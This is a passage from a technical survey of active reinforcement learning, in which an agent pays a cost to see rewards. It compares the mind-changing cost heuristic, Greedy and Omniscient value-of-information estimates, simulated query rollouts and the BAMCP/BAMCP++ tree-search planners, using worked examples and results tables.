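When λ is 0, arm 1 is the better first choice because a poor result from arm 2 would leave the agent without a good fallback. When λ is 0.9, the third arm is a decent fallback, so arm 2 is the better first choice. As with X and Y, scoring each arm separately cannot produce both orders. Even the one-step rule gets both orders right, because it takes the alternatives into account.

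The paper also proposes a "blinkered" policy, which assumes that all further observations, however many, will be of the same arm. It treats the best of the other arms as a fixed alternative, so each arm becomes a small problem like that of A and B. Computing time grows only in proportion to the number of arms. In 1,000 simulated trials with 25 yes-or-no arms, the blinkered policy did significantly better than the other policies over a wide range of observation costs. The one-step policy stopped improving as the observation cost fell, because it soon reached beliefs that no single result could overturn. In those trials, observing a poor arm cost no more than observing a good one. An agent in active reinforcement learning also receives the poor arm's reward, so it has more to lose from a long series of queries.

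### The mind-changing cost heuristic

For bandits, Krueger and colleagues wanted a rule that was quick to compute and took account of the size of the query cost. Existing algorithms for problems with hidden rewards aim for the best long-run growth rate of the loss, which doesn't depend on whether a query costs 2 or 50. Their proposal, the mind-changing cost heuristic, estimates the price of changing the agent's mind. The agent queries if and only if

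c · m̂ < α · R̂.

Here m̂ is the estimated number of queries in a row needed to bring the second-best arm's estimate level with the best arm's. R̂ is the loss the agent expects over the remaining steps if it commits now to the arm that looks best, compared with always using the arm that is truly best. R̂ equals the value of perfect information multiplied by the number of remaining steps, and the user chooses a constant α to scale it. While the condition holds, DMED, an existing bandit algorithm, picks the arm and the agent pays to see its reward. Once the condition fails, the agent commits permanently to the arm that looks best.

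The formula for the number of queries is

m̂ = max{1, ⌈2 · minᵢ ((Tᵢ + 1)Δ̂ᵢ)²⌉},

where Δ̂ᵢ is the estimated gap between arm i and the best arm, and ⌈ ⌉ means rounding up. The paper doesn't define Tᵢ, but it is presumably the number of rewards the agent has seen from arm i. The square makes sense if the total of the results drifts like a random walk. To close a gap of Δ after T observations, the total has to move by roughly (T + 1)Δ more than expected, and a random walk takes on the order of d² steps to move a distance d. With 20 observations and a gap of 0.1, m̂ is 9.

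For treatment B at the start, T is 0 and the gap is 0.2, so m̂ is 1, although changing the agent's choice of treatment takes at least two queries. With α = 1, the agent would start querying when 0.5 < 0.045n, so it would need only 12 patients instead of the optimal 48. Setting α to 1/4 raises this threshold to 45. A suitable α can make up for a poor estimate of m̂, but the formula doesn't provide a way to choose it.

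Krueger and colleagues tested the heuristic on bandits with yes-or-no rewards over 10,000 steps, at query costs of 2 and 50. They compared it with three other ways to decide when to query:

- an approximate multi-step knowledge gradient;
- querying at step t with probability 1/t, which makes about ten queries over the whole run;
- querying until DMED selects only one arm.

DMED chose the arms in every case. The last two rules ignore the query cost, and the authors say this is why those rules sometimes did badly. The mind-changing cost heuristic never quite beat the best competing rule, but it held up better when the cost changed.

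A further test used six arms, one with a success rate of 0.7, one with 0.5 and four with 0.4. The query cost was 2, so one query lost as much reward, on average, as choosing the second-best arm instead of the best for ten steps. Krueger and colleagues varied α and compared the results with an agent that stopped querying at a fixed time. The heuristic had a slightly lower average loss, and it was much less sensitive to the choice of α than the other agent was to its stopping time. This makes it easier to use on a new problem, where the right stopping time is unknown. The evidence comes from a small set of simulated bandits, and Krueger and colleagues call their experiments limited in scope.

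### When one step is enough

The one-step rule can err only by stopping too early. *Selecting Computations* proves that whenever the rule favors another observation, the optimal policy also continues. The same holds in an active bandit, because making one query and then stopping is a plan the optimal agent could follow. An agent therefore needs to look further ahead only when the rule favors stopping.

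When the rule stops, stopping is optimal if the rule would also stop at every belief the agent could reach by observing more. This condition fails for treatment B with a long horizon, because the rule would query after one success. It always holds eventually in the version with one known arm and a uniform prior, and *Selecting Computations* uses this to derive its limit on the number of trials.

The one-step rule also does well when a single result can change the choice. For an untested B, this can happen only if A's success rate is between 1/3 and 2/3. With A at 0.5, the rule makes the optimal decisions for up to 43 patients.

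Wang and Powell (2016), in *Finite-time Analysis for the Knowledge-Gradient Policy*, prove a performance guarantee for the knowledge gradient when the value of information is submodular, meaning that an observation is worth no more after other observations than before them. They show that their model has this property when there are two alternatives. The example of A and B also has two alternatives, but B's second result is worth more after a first success. Before relying on a one-step rule, one therefore has to check how results combine, not just how many alternatives there are.

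## Two forked paths: which rewards are worth buying

When an episode runs through several states, some rewards may be unavoidable, and the agent must decide which of the others are worth querying. Schulze and Evans illustrate this with two small decision processes, Late Fork and Early Fork. In both, the agent knows where every action leads but doesn't know any of the rewards. Only one state, the fork, offers a choice between two actions.

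In Late Fork, the agent passes through a series of states with one action each before reaching a fork at the end, and it should query only at the fork. In Early Fork, the agent chooses between two separate paths in the very first state. Every reward on either path helps determine which path is better, so Schulze and Evans conclude that the agent should query everywhere.

Krueger and colleagues earlier used an environment they call the "long-Y", which has the same shape as Late Fork. It is a sideways Y of length ten, with a long stem of unavoidable states that splits into two end states. Only the rewards of the two end states are worth querying.

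### Why a shared stretch drops out

A policy's expected return in one episode is the sum of all rewards, each multiplied by the number of times the policy is expected to collect it. Write d_π(s, a) for the expected number of times that policy π takes action a in state s. The difference in return between two policies π and π′ is then

Σ (d_π(s, a) − d_π′(s, a)) · R(s, a), summed over all states and actions.

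If every policy takes an action equally often, the action's term is zero whatever its reward. Suppose the two ends of a long-Y give rewards of 1 and 2. If the stem's rewards total 5, the agent gets 6 or 7 overall, and if they total −5, it gets −4 or −3. The second end is better by 1 in both cases, so learning the stem's rewards would not change the agent's choice.

The formula also covers rewards that are hard to avoid. If one policy takes an action in every episode and another takes it in nine episodes out of ten, only a tenth of the action's reward counts in the comparison. A state that every policy passes through can still matter if the agent can choose how long to stay there, because the number of visits can then differ between policies.

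An agent that ignores this can waste most of its queries. In a Late Fork with eight actions before the fork, querying every action three times takes 30 queries, and 24 of them are useless. At a query cost of 0.5, those 24 total 12. Schulze and Evans's forks give a reward of at most 1 per episode, so the agent would need twelve perfect episodes to make up the loss.

When the agent knows the dynamics, each fork is effectively a two-armed bandit. An arm of Late Fork gives a single reward at the end of the walk, while an arm of Early Fork gives the sum of several rewards, each of which the agent must pay to see separately. "Query everywhere" is therefore right about which rewards can matter, but whether a particular reward is worth its query cost depends on what the agent knows about the others.

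### Knowing one reward more, or one reward less

Krueger and colleagues estimate the value of each reward R(s, a) separately by comparing an informed agent with an ignorant one:

VOI = E[V(π_inf) − V(π_ign)].

V is the expected return over one episode, and E averages over the environments the agent considers possible. The policies π_inf and π_ign are optimal for the rewards that the informed and ignorant agents expect, respectively. The paper defines the two agents in two ways.

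- For Greedy VOI, the ignorant agent is the present agent, and the informed agent knows R(s, a) in addition.
- For Omniscient VOI, the informed agent knows every reward. The ignorant agent knows every reward except R(s, a), about which it has the present agent's belief.

Greedy VOI thus measures the value of learning R(s, a) before any other reward, and Omniscient VOI measures the value of learning it last. Both are zero for an unavoidable reward when beliefs about different rewards are independent, because the informed and ignorant agents choose equally good policies.

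The number of times the agent should query a state-action is then

N(s, a) = k · E · VOI / c,

where E now stands for the number of episodes remaining and k is a constant that controls how eager the agent is to query. If knowing a reward is worth 0.02 per episode, 500 episodes remain and a query costs 2, the formula gives five queries at k = 1.

At k = 1, the agent spends as much on queries as perfect knowledge of that reward would be worth. *Selecting Computations* proves that this is the upper limit for the average number of observations, so k should normally be smaller. Krueger and colleagues acknowledge that the estimate also leaves out the reward the agent gives up to reach the state.

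### Two rewards that matter only together

Both estimates can be wrong even in a very small Early Fork. Suppose path A has a known return of 1.6 per episode. Path B has two steps, each with a reward that is either 0 or 1 with equal probability and stays the same in every episode. Path B's expected return is 1, so an agent that learns nothing takes A.

If the agent learned that one step of B gives a reward of 1, it would expect 1.5 from B and still take A. If it learned that the reward is 0, it would expect only 0.5. Learning either reward alone can't change its choice, so Greedy VOI is zero for both. The formula then gives zero queries for any k and any number of episodes.

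Knowing both rewards gains the agent an average of 0.1 per episode, because with probability 1/4 both steps give a reward, and B is then better than A by 0.4. Omniscient VOI assigns this whole gain to each reward, because an agent that knows only the other one would still take A. The two estimates therefore add up to 0.2, twice the true value.

The agent can do better than buying both rewards outright. It can try B once, query the first step, and query the second step only if the first paid. If the first step paid nothing, B can never pay more than 1, and the agent goes back to A. With c = 0.5, the expected cost of this plan is

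0.6 + 0.5 + ½ · 0.5 = 1.35,

where 0.6 is the average loss from taking B instead of A for one episode. At 0.1 per episode, 14 further episodes repay the cost.

Omniscient VOI with k = 1 gives 0.2 queries of each step per remaining episode, so the agent would plan to query each step once with as few as five episodes left. Over five episodes, it can gain only 0.5 on average. Setting k to 1/3 would raise the threshold to 15 episodes, which is correct here, but nothing in the formula justifies that value, and another problem would need a different one.

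Greedy VOI fails for the same reason the one-step rule failed on the treatment that needed two successes. Once the agent knows that the first step of B gives a reward, the Greedy VOI of the second step rises from 0 to 0.2 per episode, but an agent guided by Greedy VOI never learns this about the first step. *Optimal Value of Information in Graphical Models* (Krause and Guestrin, 2014) shows that the value of information is not submodular in general.

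Chen and Waggoner (2017), in *Informational Substitutes*, call such pieces of information complements because each is worth more with the other. In their example, temperature and dew point each predict rain poorly alone, but together they predict it well because rain is likely when the two are close. Pieces of information are substitutes when each is worth less once the other is known, as with a barometer reading and a look at the clouds.

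At the start, learning the reward at one end of the long-Y makes learning the reward at the other end less valuable. Krueger and colleagues gave their agent a standard normal prior for each state's reward, so once the agent learns whether one end is good or bad, it can already choose between the two. The table compares the estimates for both problems, in reward per episode.

| | Paths A and B | Long-Y |
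|---|---|---|
| Greedy VOI of each reward | 0 | 0.399 |
| Omniscient VOI of each reward | 0.1 | 0.165 |
| Sum of the two Greedy estimates | 0 | 0.798 |
| Sum of the two Omniscient estimates | 0.2 | 0.330 |
| True value of knowing both | 0.1 | 0.564 |

In the long-Y, Greedy VOI is too high and Omniscient VOI is too low, the reverse of what happens with paths A and B. With 4,096 episodes ahead and k = 1, an agent that followed the initial Greedy estimates exactly would spend about 3,270 on queries, even though knowing both rewards exactly would gain it at most about 2,310. No single k corrects the error in both problems, because the direction of the error depends on how the rewards combine.

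The Shapley value, a method from game theory for sharing a joint gain, removes the double counting by averaging over the orders in which the agent could learn the rewards. *Explaining and Improving Information Complementarities in Multi-Agent Decision-making* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2025) uses it to divide credit among pieces of information that may be worthless alone. With only two rewards, the Shapley value is the average of the Greedy and Omniscient estimates. It gives 0.05 to each step of B and 0.282 to each end of the long-Y, and both pairs add up to the true value. It still doesn't reflect that the agent should buy B's second reward only after the first one pays, and with many rewards there are very many orders to average over.

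Choosing which complements to buy is hard in general. Chen and Waggoner study a buyer who must pick a set of signals within a budget and can calculate the value of any set. If the signals are substitutes, a fast algorithm can guarantee about 63% of the best achievable value. If they are complements, no algorithm can guarantee any positive fraction of it without evaluating exponentially many sets, even when the signals are independent and equally likely to be 0 or 1, like the two rewards on path B. This is a worst-case result, and with two rewards there are only four sets to check.

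A compromise is to look a few observations ahead. *NeuronSifter* (2026) describes an agent that chooses measurements before selecting an intervention on the nervous system. The agent adds the expected value of later steps to its one-step estimate, which lets it account for measurements that are more useful together, and it replans after each result. Looking two queries ahead would be enough to find the right plan for paths A and B, but a path with ten uncertain steps might require looking ten queries ahead.

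### Simulating a whole query strategy

Krueger and colleagues also tried an approach that doesn't estimate the value of seeing each individual reward. Their baseline agent queries each state-action pair the first N times it visits that pair. To choose N, their Simulated Query Rollout (SQR) algorithm draws many possible environments from the agent's belief, simulates the agent in each one over all the episodes, and picks the N with the highest average return after query costs.

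The agent chooses its actions by posterior sampling, both inside and outside the simulation. At the start of each episode, it draws one set of rewards from its belief and follows the plan that would be best if those rewards were true. *Why is Posterior Sampling Better than Optimism for Reinforcement Learning?* (Osband and Van Roy, 2016) analyses this method for agents that see every reward without querying. Posterior sampling doesn't determine when to query, so the agent needs a separate rule for that, such as SQR.

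For paths A and B, the averages that SQR would estimate are easy to calculate. An agent that never queries (N = 0) draws two successes for B in a quarter of all episodes and then takes B, which on average earns 0.6 less than A. It therefore averages 1.45 per episode, less than the 1.6 it would get by always taking A. With N = 1, the agent also wastes 0.5 on querying path A, whose reward it already knows. But it learns both rewards the first time it tries B and averages 1.7 per episode from then on, so over ten episodes or more it earns more than with N = 0.

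SQR's simulated agent queries both of B's rewards and then uses what it has learned, so SQR captures their joint value, which Greedy VOI misses. SQR also accounts for how the agent actually behaves. The value-of-information estimates assume that an uninformed agent always takes the path with the higher expected reward, but a posterior-sampling agent sometimes takes B until it learns not to. Information is worth more to such an agent, so querying is worthwhile from ten episodes rather than the 15 that the better plan requires.

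The drawback is that N is the same for every state-action pair, so in a long-Y the agent would query rewards in the stem as often as those at the ends. SQR could in principle compare strategies that treat states differently, but evaluating each one requires simulating all the episodes in many environments, so Krueger and colleagues could consider only a small set.

An approximate version, ASQR, saves computation by assuming that the agent learns the rewards it queries without visiting their states. For paths A and B, this ignores the four episodes that pass, on average, before a draw sends the agent to B. ASQR is quick enough to run again at the start of every episode, which Krueger and colleagues call "ASQR in the loop". The agent can then adjust N to its current belief and the number of episodes left, so that it doesn't pay to see a reward it discovers too late to use the information.

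### The chain, the long-Y and the grid

Krueger and colleagues compared these methods in three environments, with query costs of 1 and 10. Each run lasted 4,096 episodes, and the agent knew both this number and the dynamics.

- The chain has ten states and a reward only at the far end.
- The long-Y also has length ten, and most of its states are unavoidable.
- The grid has four rows and four columns, with rewards of 0, 1/3, 2/3 and 1 along the diagonal and 0 everywhere else.

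The chain comes from Osband and Van Roy, who use it to test exploration. At each step the agent goes left or right, and only a policy that goes right every time has a positive expected reward. With ten steps, an agent that picked its moves at random would go right every time in about one in 1,024 episodes, or four times in a whole run. Krueger and colleagues made the moves deterministic and gave each state-action its own unknown reward. The agent can go either way in every state, so it can avoid any given state-action and gains nothing here from recognizing unavoidable rewards.

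The advantage of the value-of-information methods was clearest on the long-Y, where they made no queries on the stem. However, they tended to query more than was worthwhile. One likely reason is that they use the value of perfect information, as if a few queries would reveal a reward exactly. The agent in these experiments assumed that observed rewards have a variance of 1 around their average. Under its prior, five observations of a reward still leave its estimate of that average with a standard deviation of about 0.41, which is more than the difference between neighbouring rewards on the grid's diagonal.

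Never querying worked so well on the chain at a query cost of 10 partly because queries were expensive relative to the possible return. If the reward at the end were 1, the best possible return would be 4,096, earned by going right in every episode. Querying each of the 20 state-actions five times would cost 1,000, about a quarter of that return. At a query cost of 1, the same queries would take about a fortieth. An agent that never queries also keeps drawing imaginary rewards from its prior. Some draws presumably put a large reward at the far end, so the agent goes there and collects the real reward without seeing it.

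Krueger and colleagues conclude that it helps to update the query strategy during the run and to query some state-actions more than others, but they note that their results are not a rigorous evaluation of their algorithms. The support for selective querying is also limited, because they designed the long-Y to contain many useless rewards, which an agent that knows the dynamics can identify before it starts. The experiments provide less evidence about how well the estimates rank rewards that do matter, or about what happens when beliefs about different rewards are related.

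Finding unavoidable states is harder for an agent without a model of the dynamics. Krueger and colleagues suggest that visit counts could provide some information, since the agent visits an unavoidable state in every episode. But counts alone could mislead the agent. In Early Fork, an agent that always takes the same path also visits the states on that path in every episode, yet it needs to know their rewards to decide whether to switch.

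## Tree search that learns when to query

SQR simulates whole runs, but it can compare only a few query strategies, each fixed in advance. Monte Carlo tree search, best known from programs that play Go and chess, also simulates runs, but it builds its plan as it does so, and a later query can depend on the result of an earlier one. In *Efficient Bayes-Adaptive Reinforcement Learning using Sample-Based Search*, Arthur Guez, David Silver and Peter Dayan adapted the method to planning over beliefs and called the result Bayes-Adaptive Monte-Carlo Planning (BAMCP). Schulze and Evans started from BAMCP and found that it needed changes before it would query rewards.

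### How BAMCP chooses one action

BAMCP plans again before every real action. It builds a tree in which each node is a possible history from the present onward, and that history determines what the agent would believe at that point. For every action at a node, the tree stores how often simulations have tried it and the average return that followed.

1. Sample a world. The agent draws one complete set of unknowns from its current belief, and the whole simulation takes place in that world.
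2. Select. At each node already in the tree, the simulation takes the action with the highest upper confidence bound.
3. Expand. When the simulation reaches a history that is not yet in the tree, it adds one node.
4. Roll out. From there a simple policy, called the rollout policy, picks the remaining actions without adding nodes.
5. Back up. Each action taken inside the tree averages the return that followed it into its estimate.

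When the simulations run out, the agent takes the action with the highest estimate at the root, observes the result, updates its belief and plans again.

The upper confidence bound of action a at a node is

Q(a) + u · √(log N / N(a)),

where Q(a) is the average return so far, N counts visits to the node, N(a) counts trials of the action, and the constant u sets how much the search explores. An action that has done badly gets fewer trials, but the second term keeps growing while the search neglects it, so the search always comes back to it eventually.

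Step 1 saves a lot of computation because the agent doesn't have to apply Bayes' rule at every node as its belief changes. Guez and colleagues proved that sampling once at the root has the same effect, because the choice of action at a node doesn't depend on which world the simulation drew. Suppose the agent draws treatment B's success rate from a uniform prior and gives B to a simulated patient. Worlds with high success rates produce more successes, so they make up more of the simulations that reach the "success" node. The average success rate among those simulations is 2/3, the same as Bayes' rule gives. *Bayes Adaptive Monte Carlo Tree Search for Offline Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2024), which adapts BAMCP to learning from stored data, relies on the same argument.

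### A query adds branches

BAMCP needs few changes to handle rewards that are visible only after a query. Each action appears at every node both with and without a query. A query subtracts c from the simulated return, and the tree branches on the observed reward. Without a query there is no observed reward to branch on, so all the sampled worlds continue to the same node.

In a bandit with two arms and yes-or-no rewards, each node then has four actions, since either arm can be pulled with or without a query. Pulling an arm has one possible successor without a query and two with one, so each node has six successors, compared with four in an ordinary bandit. Over fifteen trials, this raises the number of possible histories from about 1.1 billion to about 470 billion. Many of these lead to the same belief, but a tree of histories stores them separately. Since each simulation adds at most one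 node, 200,000 simulations could cover every history of six trials but not every history of seven. In practice, the search goes deeper in branches where returns look good and barely explores those where they look bad.

### Why plain BAMCP almost never queries

A simulated query costs c immediately, and it can be worth that cost only if the rest of the simulation uses what the query revealed. BAMCP's rollouts don't use this information. Their policy comes from Q-learning, which keeps an estimate of each action's value and moves it a little towards each new result, but BAMCP trains the Q-learner only on results from the real environment. Schulze and Evans point out that even if a simulated arm gave a reward ten times out of ten, the rollout would be just as likely to choose the other arm.

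The error is large in the earlier example with fifty patients, where treatment A succeeds half the time, B's success rate has a uniform prior, and a query costs 0.5. Suppose a simulation gives B to the first patient, queries, and then starts a rollout that picks treatments at random. Later patients succeed with probability 7/12 on average after a simulated success and 5/12 after a failure. These average to 1/2, the same as without the query. The search therefore values the query at 24.5 and never querying at 25, although querying once and then using the better-looking treatment is worth about 28.6. A longer horizon would not help, because a rollout that ignores the simulated result gains nothing from it.

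Inside the tree, later choices can depend on the query's result. But, as in the earlier break-even calculation, those choices must be good for more than six later patients before the query recovers its cost. The selection rule makes the tree unlikely to grow that far. With u = 3, the value Guez and colleagues used, and a query that looks 0.5 worse than the alternative, the rule would give the query only about 400 of 200,000 simulations. Some of those 400 must also try poor follow-up actions, which lowers the averages further.

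Schulze and Evans describe the outcome as a vicious circle. The Q-learner improves only if the agent makes real queries, and the agent makes real queries only if simulated queries lead to higher returns. That requires the simulations to exploit the information from those queries, which an untrained Q-learner cannot do.

### What BAMCP++ changes

Schulze and Evans call their version BAMCP++. Its rollout policy still starts each simulation with what the Q-learner has learned from real queries, but a copy of the Q-learner then continues learning from the rewards that the simulation queries inside the tree. The rollout policy chooses actions at random, favouring those with higher estimates in this copy. Each simulation begins with a fresh copy because it takes place in a different sampled world.

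As a hypothetical example, suppose the copy starts with an estimate of 0.5 for both treatments and moves halfway towards each result. After a queried success with B, its estimate for B is 0.75, and with a fairly sharp preference for higher estimates it gives B to about 92% of later patients. After a failure, it gives B to about 8%. The simulated query is now worth about 28.0 on average instead of 24.5, so it beats never querying. The copy only crudely approximates a Bayesian belief, but its estimates move in the right direction.

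The copy must learn only from queried rewards. If it also learned from unqueried rewards in the simulation, it would get the same information without querying, and a query would again look worthless. The rollout never queries, so if a plan includes several queries, they must all fall within the part of the future that the tree already covers.

The other change, delayed tree expansion, deals with noise. The number of successes among fifty patients who each recover with probability 1/2 has a standard deviation of about 3.5, seven times the query cost. A few unlucky rollouts can therefore make a good query look bad, and the upper confidence bound rule will then rarely try it again. BAMCP++ collects several rollouts from a new node before using the selection rule to choose among that node's actions. Averaging 100 rollouts, for example, would reduce the standard deviation to about 0.35. Both changes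 require more computing time, because learning during a simulation slows each rollout and delaying expansion keeps the tree shallower for the same number of simulations.

### What the convergence guarantee covers

Guez and colleagues state a theorem that BAMCP's value estimate at the root converges to the Bayes-optimal value, up to a chosen numerical precision, as the number of simulations goes to infinity. Schulze and Evans extend the claim to BAMCP++, arguing that the upper confidence bound eventually leads the search to explore every branch, so the tree covers every possible future and the rollout policy no longer matters.

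The same argument applies to plain BAMCP when the agent must query to see rewards, so both algorithms have the guarantee, even the one that almost never queries in practice. The guarantee doesn't specify how many simulations are enough, and the policy it guarantees is best only for the agent's prior, which may be poor.

The proof of BAMCP's theorem also has a gap, because it relies on an incomplete 2006 analysis of UCT, the tree search that uses the selection rule above. *Non-Asymptotic Analysis of Monte Carlo Tree Search* (Shah, Xie and Xu, 2019) showed that the analysis treats the returns at a node as if they converged as quickly as independent samples, even though they depend on choices that the search is still revising further down the tree. The paper proves convergence for a different exploration term, which replaces the logarithm of the number of visits with a power, but BAMCP and BAMCP++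 both use the logarithm. The result about sampling worlds at the root doesn't depend on the UCT analysis.

Even the corrected method converges slowly. Its error shrinks in proportion to 1/√n for n simulations, so cutting the error to a quarter takes sixteen times as many simulations. Chang (2024) calls this rate "dispiriting" in *On the Convergence Rate of MCTS for the Optimal Value Estimation*.

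The worst cases are far worse, as *Super-Exponential Regret for UCT, AlphaGo and Variants* (Orseau and Munos, 2024) shows with a chain in which the search can stop at any step. Stopping immediately gives a reward just below the maximum of 1, and the reward for stopping falls with each further step, but reaching the end gives 1. For a chain of 16 steps, the paper's inequalities imply that UCT needs at least e³², or about 80 trillion, simulations to reach the end for the first time, although a complete binary tree of that depth has only 65,536 paths. Active reinforcement learning is less extreme but poses a similar problem, because a query looks like a loss until a long run of good choices makes up for it.

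### Two arms with success rates of 0.2 and 0.8

Schulze and Evans first compared the two algorithms on a bandit with success rates of 0.2 and 0.8, a query cost of 0.5 and horizons of up to 40 trials. Both algorithms used 200,000 simulations per decision and a Beta prior with both parameters set to 0.5, which favours extreme success rates. They chose the exploration constant and the delay before expansion with a grid search, which tries many combinations of settings, and averaged the returns over 100 runs.

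BAMCP++ mostly came close to the benchmark, an agent that always used the better arm and made up to three queries. Plain BAMCP did little better than choosing arms at random because it rarely queried. With 30 trials, a Bayes-optimal agent always queries at the start, but BAMCP almost never did. With 50 trials, it queried with low probability. When BAMCP did see a reward, it used the information sensibly.

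BAMCP++ was near-optimal only for horizons above 15. Part of its shortfall at horizons of 15 or less arises because the benchmark assumes the better arm is known in advance. At 15 trials, the benchmark with three queries earns 10.5, while a Bayes-optimal agent would average about 9.5 on this bandit. The search itself also failed at a horizon of 12, where BAMCP++ did poorly although a Bayes-optimal agent would have queried. At 15, the search still ranked not querying as the best option after 100,000 simulations.

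Schulze and Evans explain that a query at such a short horizon is worthwhile only if the agent then acts almost flawlessly, and most simulated continuations contain mistakes. In the exact solution to the 15-trial problem, the best plan under the prior is to query once on the first trial and then commit, for an expected return of 8.75. Never querying gives 7.5, but delaying the query until the second trial gives 8.625, so at the root the search has to detect a difference of only 0.125 between noisy averages.

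A mistake of that size matters mainly because the agent can repeat it. On the next trial, the agent faces the same choice with one fewer trial left, and it loses another 0.125 if it postpones again. After ten postponements it has lost the full 1.25 that the query was worth, and by then it is right not to query.

BAMCP++ is also the planner from the three-state task described earlier, a small Late Fork, where it queried only where it had a choice. Its returns were close to the maximum for horizons above 17 episodes. The agent knew in advance which actions were unavoidable, even in the version where it had to learn where those actions led.

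### The same weakness without query costs

Schulze and Evans also tested BAMCP on an ordinary problem, the Double-Loop, to find out whether having to query for rewards had caused its failure. Two loops start from the same state, and the best policy goes all the way round the left one. The agent knows the rewards but has to learn the dynamics.

In the original experiments, on loops of length 4, BAMCP averaged 387.6 over 1,000 steps, the highest score among eight algorithms. Schulze and Evans lengthened the loops, keeping the exploration constant at 3 and using 10,000 simulations. BAMCP's performance dropped quickly beyond length 4, and by length 10 it was no better than a simple Q-learner.

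Suppose the agent has tried both loops and thinks the far end of the left loop is probably worse than the right loop. It should still explore the left loop if that loop might turn out better, because it could then go round it many times. A simulation counts this benefit only if the simulated agent reaches the far end and then keeps going back. This takes more steps in longer loops, and uninformed rollouts are less likely to do it. The original result on short loops is therefore weak evidence about problems in which exploration is rewarded only after a long sequence of correct actions, whether or not the agent pays to see rewards.

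### BAMCP++ against simpler query rules

Schulze and Evans then compared BAMCP++ with two methods that need much less computation. Both combined a rule for when to query with an ε-greedy Q-learner, which usually takes the action with the highest estimated value and otherwise takes a random one.

First-N queries each action in each state on the first N visits, like the baseline agent of Krueger and colleagues. Once it has queried an action N times, it no longer picks that action for exploration.

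The other rule adapts the mind-changing cost heuristic from bandits to problems with several states. The agent queries whenever

c · μ < E · (Q_max − V),

where E is the number of episodes left, Q_max is an upper limit on the return from one episode, V is the value of the best policy found so far, and μ is a constant that the user must tune. It stands in for the number of queries needed to change the agent's mind, which is hard to estimate here. Because Q_max is the largest return that could conceivably occur, the difference may never close. If the best policy really earns 0.8 per episode and the limit is 1, an agent with c = 0.5 and μ = 4 keeps querying until only ten episodes are left, even if it found the best policy at the start.

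The test problems were 25 random MDPs with five states and three actions each, plus Early Fork and Late Fork in two lengths. The query cost was 0.5 throughout. The table gives the mean returns. The maximum return on the forks is 1 per episode, so 30 or 50 in total.

| Problem | Episodes | BAMCP++ | Mind-changing cost | First-N |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random MDPs | – | 60.2 | 48.5 | 55.7 |
| Late Fork, length 4 | 30 | 28.2 | 25.1 | 26.1 |
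| Late Fork, length 5 | 30 | 27.4 | 25.7 | 25.6 |
| Early Fork, length 4 | 30 | 25.9 | 22.8 | 24.5 |
| Early Fork, length 5 | 30 | 23.8 | 22.8 | 23.7 |
| Late Fork, length 4 | 50 | 45.2 | 41.7 | 46.3 |
| Late Fork, length 5 | 50 | 43.5 | 42.1 | 45.2 |
| Early Fork, length 4 | 50 | 41.2 | 40.1 | 43.2 |
| Early Fork, length 5 | 50 | 32.9 | 39.3 | 42.9 |

On the random MDPs, BAMCP++ earned more than First-N without making more queries, which suggests that it chose its queries better. Its lead of 4.5 is small compared with the standard deviations of 8.8 for BAMCP++ and 16 for First-N. BAMCP++ also had a perfect prior for this test, the distribution from which Schulze and Evans drew the MDPs.

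On all four fork problems, BAMCP++ did best with 30 episodes, though by only 0.1 on the longer Early Fork, and First-N did best with 50. Their distances from the maximum return help explain the reversal. On the longer Early Fork, First-N fell 6.3 short of the maximum over 30 episodes and 7.1 short over 50, while BAMCP++ fell 6.2 and 17.1 short. First-N makes its queries early, so their total cost stays about the same however many episodes follow. Querying one action in each of ten states costs 5 in either case.

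Schulze and Evans attribute this to the size of the search. The longer Early Fork, with 50 episodes, has ten states and runs for 250 steps, so the agent had to plan over a far larger tree with the same 200,000 simulations per step. The best ways of exploring became a smaller part of what it could simulate. A Bayes-optimal agent would gain from a longer horizon because it would have more time to use what it learned. An approximate planner with a fixed simulation budget can lose some or all of that gain because the search is harder.

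Early Fork also suits First-N, because every reward there can affect the choice of path. On Late Fork, First-N wastes queries on unavoidable actions, but over 50 episodes this hurt less than BAMCP++'s search errors.

Schulze and Evans chose settings for BAMCP++ and First-N on random MDPs and kept them for the forks. They first did the same for the mind-changing cost heuristic, but it queried so much that they tuned it separately for each problem. Even with this advantage, it came last in most rows. BAMCP++ also kept its prior from the random MDPs. That prior was wrong for the forks, which may have contributed to its losses.

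First-N's good results depend on the problems sharing a suitable N. All the rewards were yes-or-no, which limits their variance, and the values of competing actions were rarely close. Schulze and Evans note that a problem could combine rewards with variances of 1 and 1,000. Estimating both averages equally well would take a thousand times as many queries for the noisier reward, which no single N allows. None of the test problems contained such a mixture, so the experiments don't show how much better BAMCP++ would perform on one.

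### Bayes-adaptive planners since 2025

Research on Bayes-adaptive planning has continued, and *Beyond Markovian* (2025) applies the framework to reasoning in language models. But there appear to be no published tests of planners from 2025 or 2026 on problems where the agent must pay to see rewards.

Some newer methods could help with uninformed rollouts. *Belief Embedding Tree Search* (Solinas, Haluška and colleagues, 2026) replaces rollouts with a neural network that estimates the value of each new node from a compressed description of the belief there. In principle, this estimate could reflect a query's usefulness as soon as the query's simulated result changed the belief. At the root, the planner also tries every action from the same sampled state with the same random numbers. Comparing an action with and without a query in this way would remove much of the noise that makes small differences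 hard to detect. The planner matched or beat its competitors on three standard problems with hidden states, but these problems don't charge for seeing rewards.

de Vries, He and colleagues (2026), in *VariBASed*, come a little closer, with a gridworld in which the agent is uncertain about the rewards but sees them for free. More planning improved performance there. In their other test, which involved finding the maximum of an unknown function, it made performance slightly worse.

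*Efficient Bayes-Adaptive Reinforcement Learning with Temporal Logic Specifications* (Hau and Abate, 2026) extends BAMCP to tasks stated as logical formulas, such as reaching a goal while always avoiding a hazard. The agent computes its own reward by tracking progress on the formula, so it does not have to pay to see the reward. In problems with finitely many states, the rollouts still come from a Q-learner trained only on real experience. If the agent had to pay to see rewards, the planner would probably run into the same vicious circle as BAMCP.

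Tree search can also perform poorly when its prior is unsuitable. In *Neurosymbolic Reasoning with Incremental Knowledge for Sample Efficient Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning* (2026), BAMCP's routes had about twice the path cost of those found by D*, a planner that assumes every cell is free until it meets a wall. The agent knew about the overall layout, but BAMCP's prior treated each transition separately and could not represent that knowledge. A prior that treated each reward separately would have a similar drawback when the agent must pay to see rewards, because the agent could not use one query to learn about several rewards.

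Other recent work avoids planning over changing beliefs. *EUBRL* (2025) describes full Bayesian planning as typically intractable and instead repeatedly solves an ordinary MDP built from the agent's current average estimates. The belief changes only between rounds of planning. In active reinforcement learning, a plan made this way would include the cost of a query but none of its benefit, because a query only changes the belief.

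## A corridor with a button: why ordinary exploration never pays

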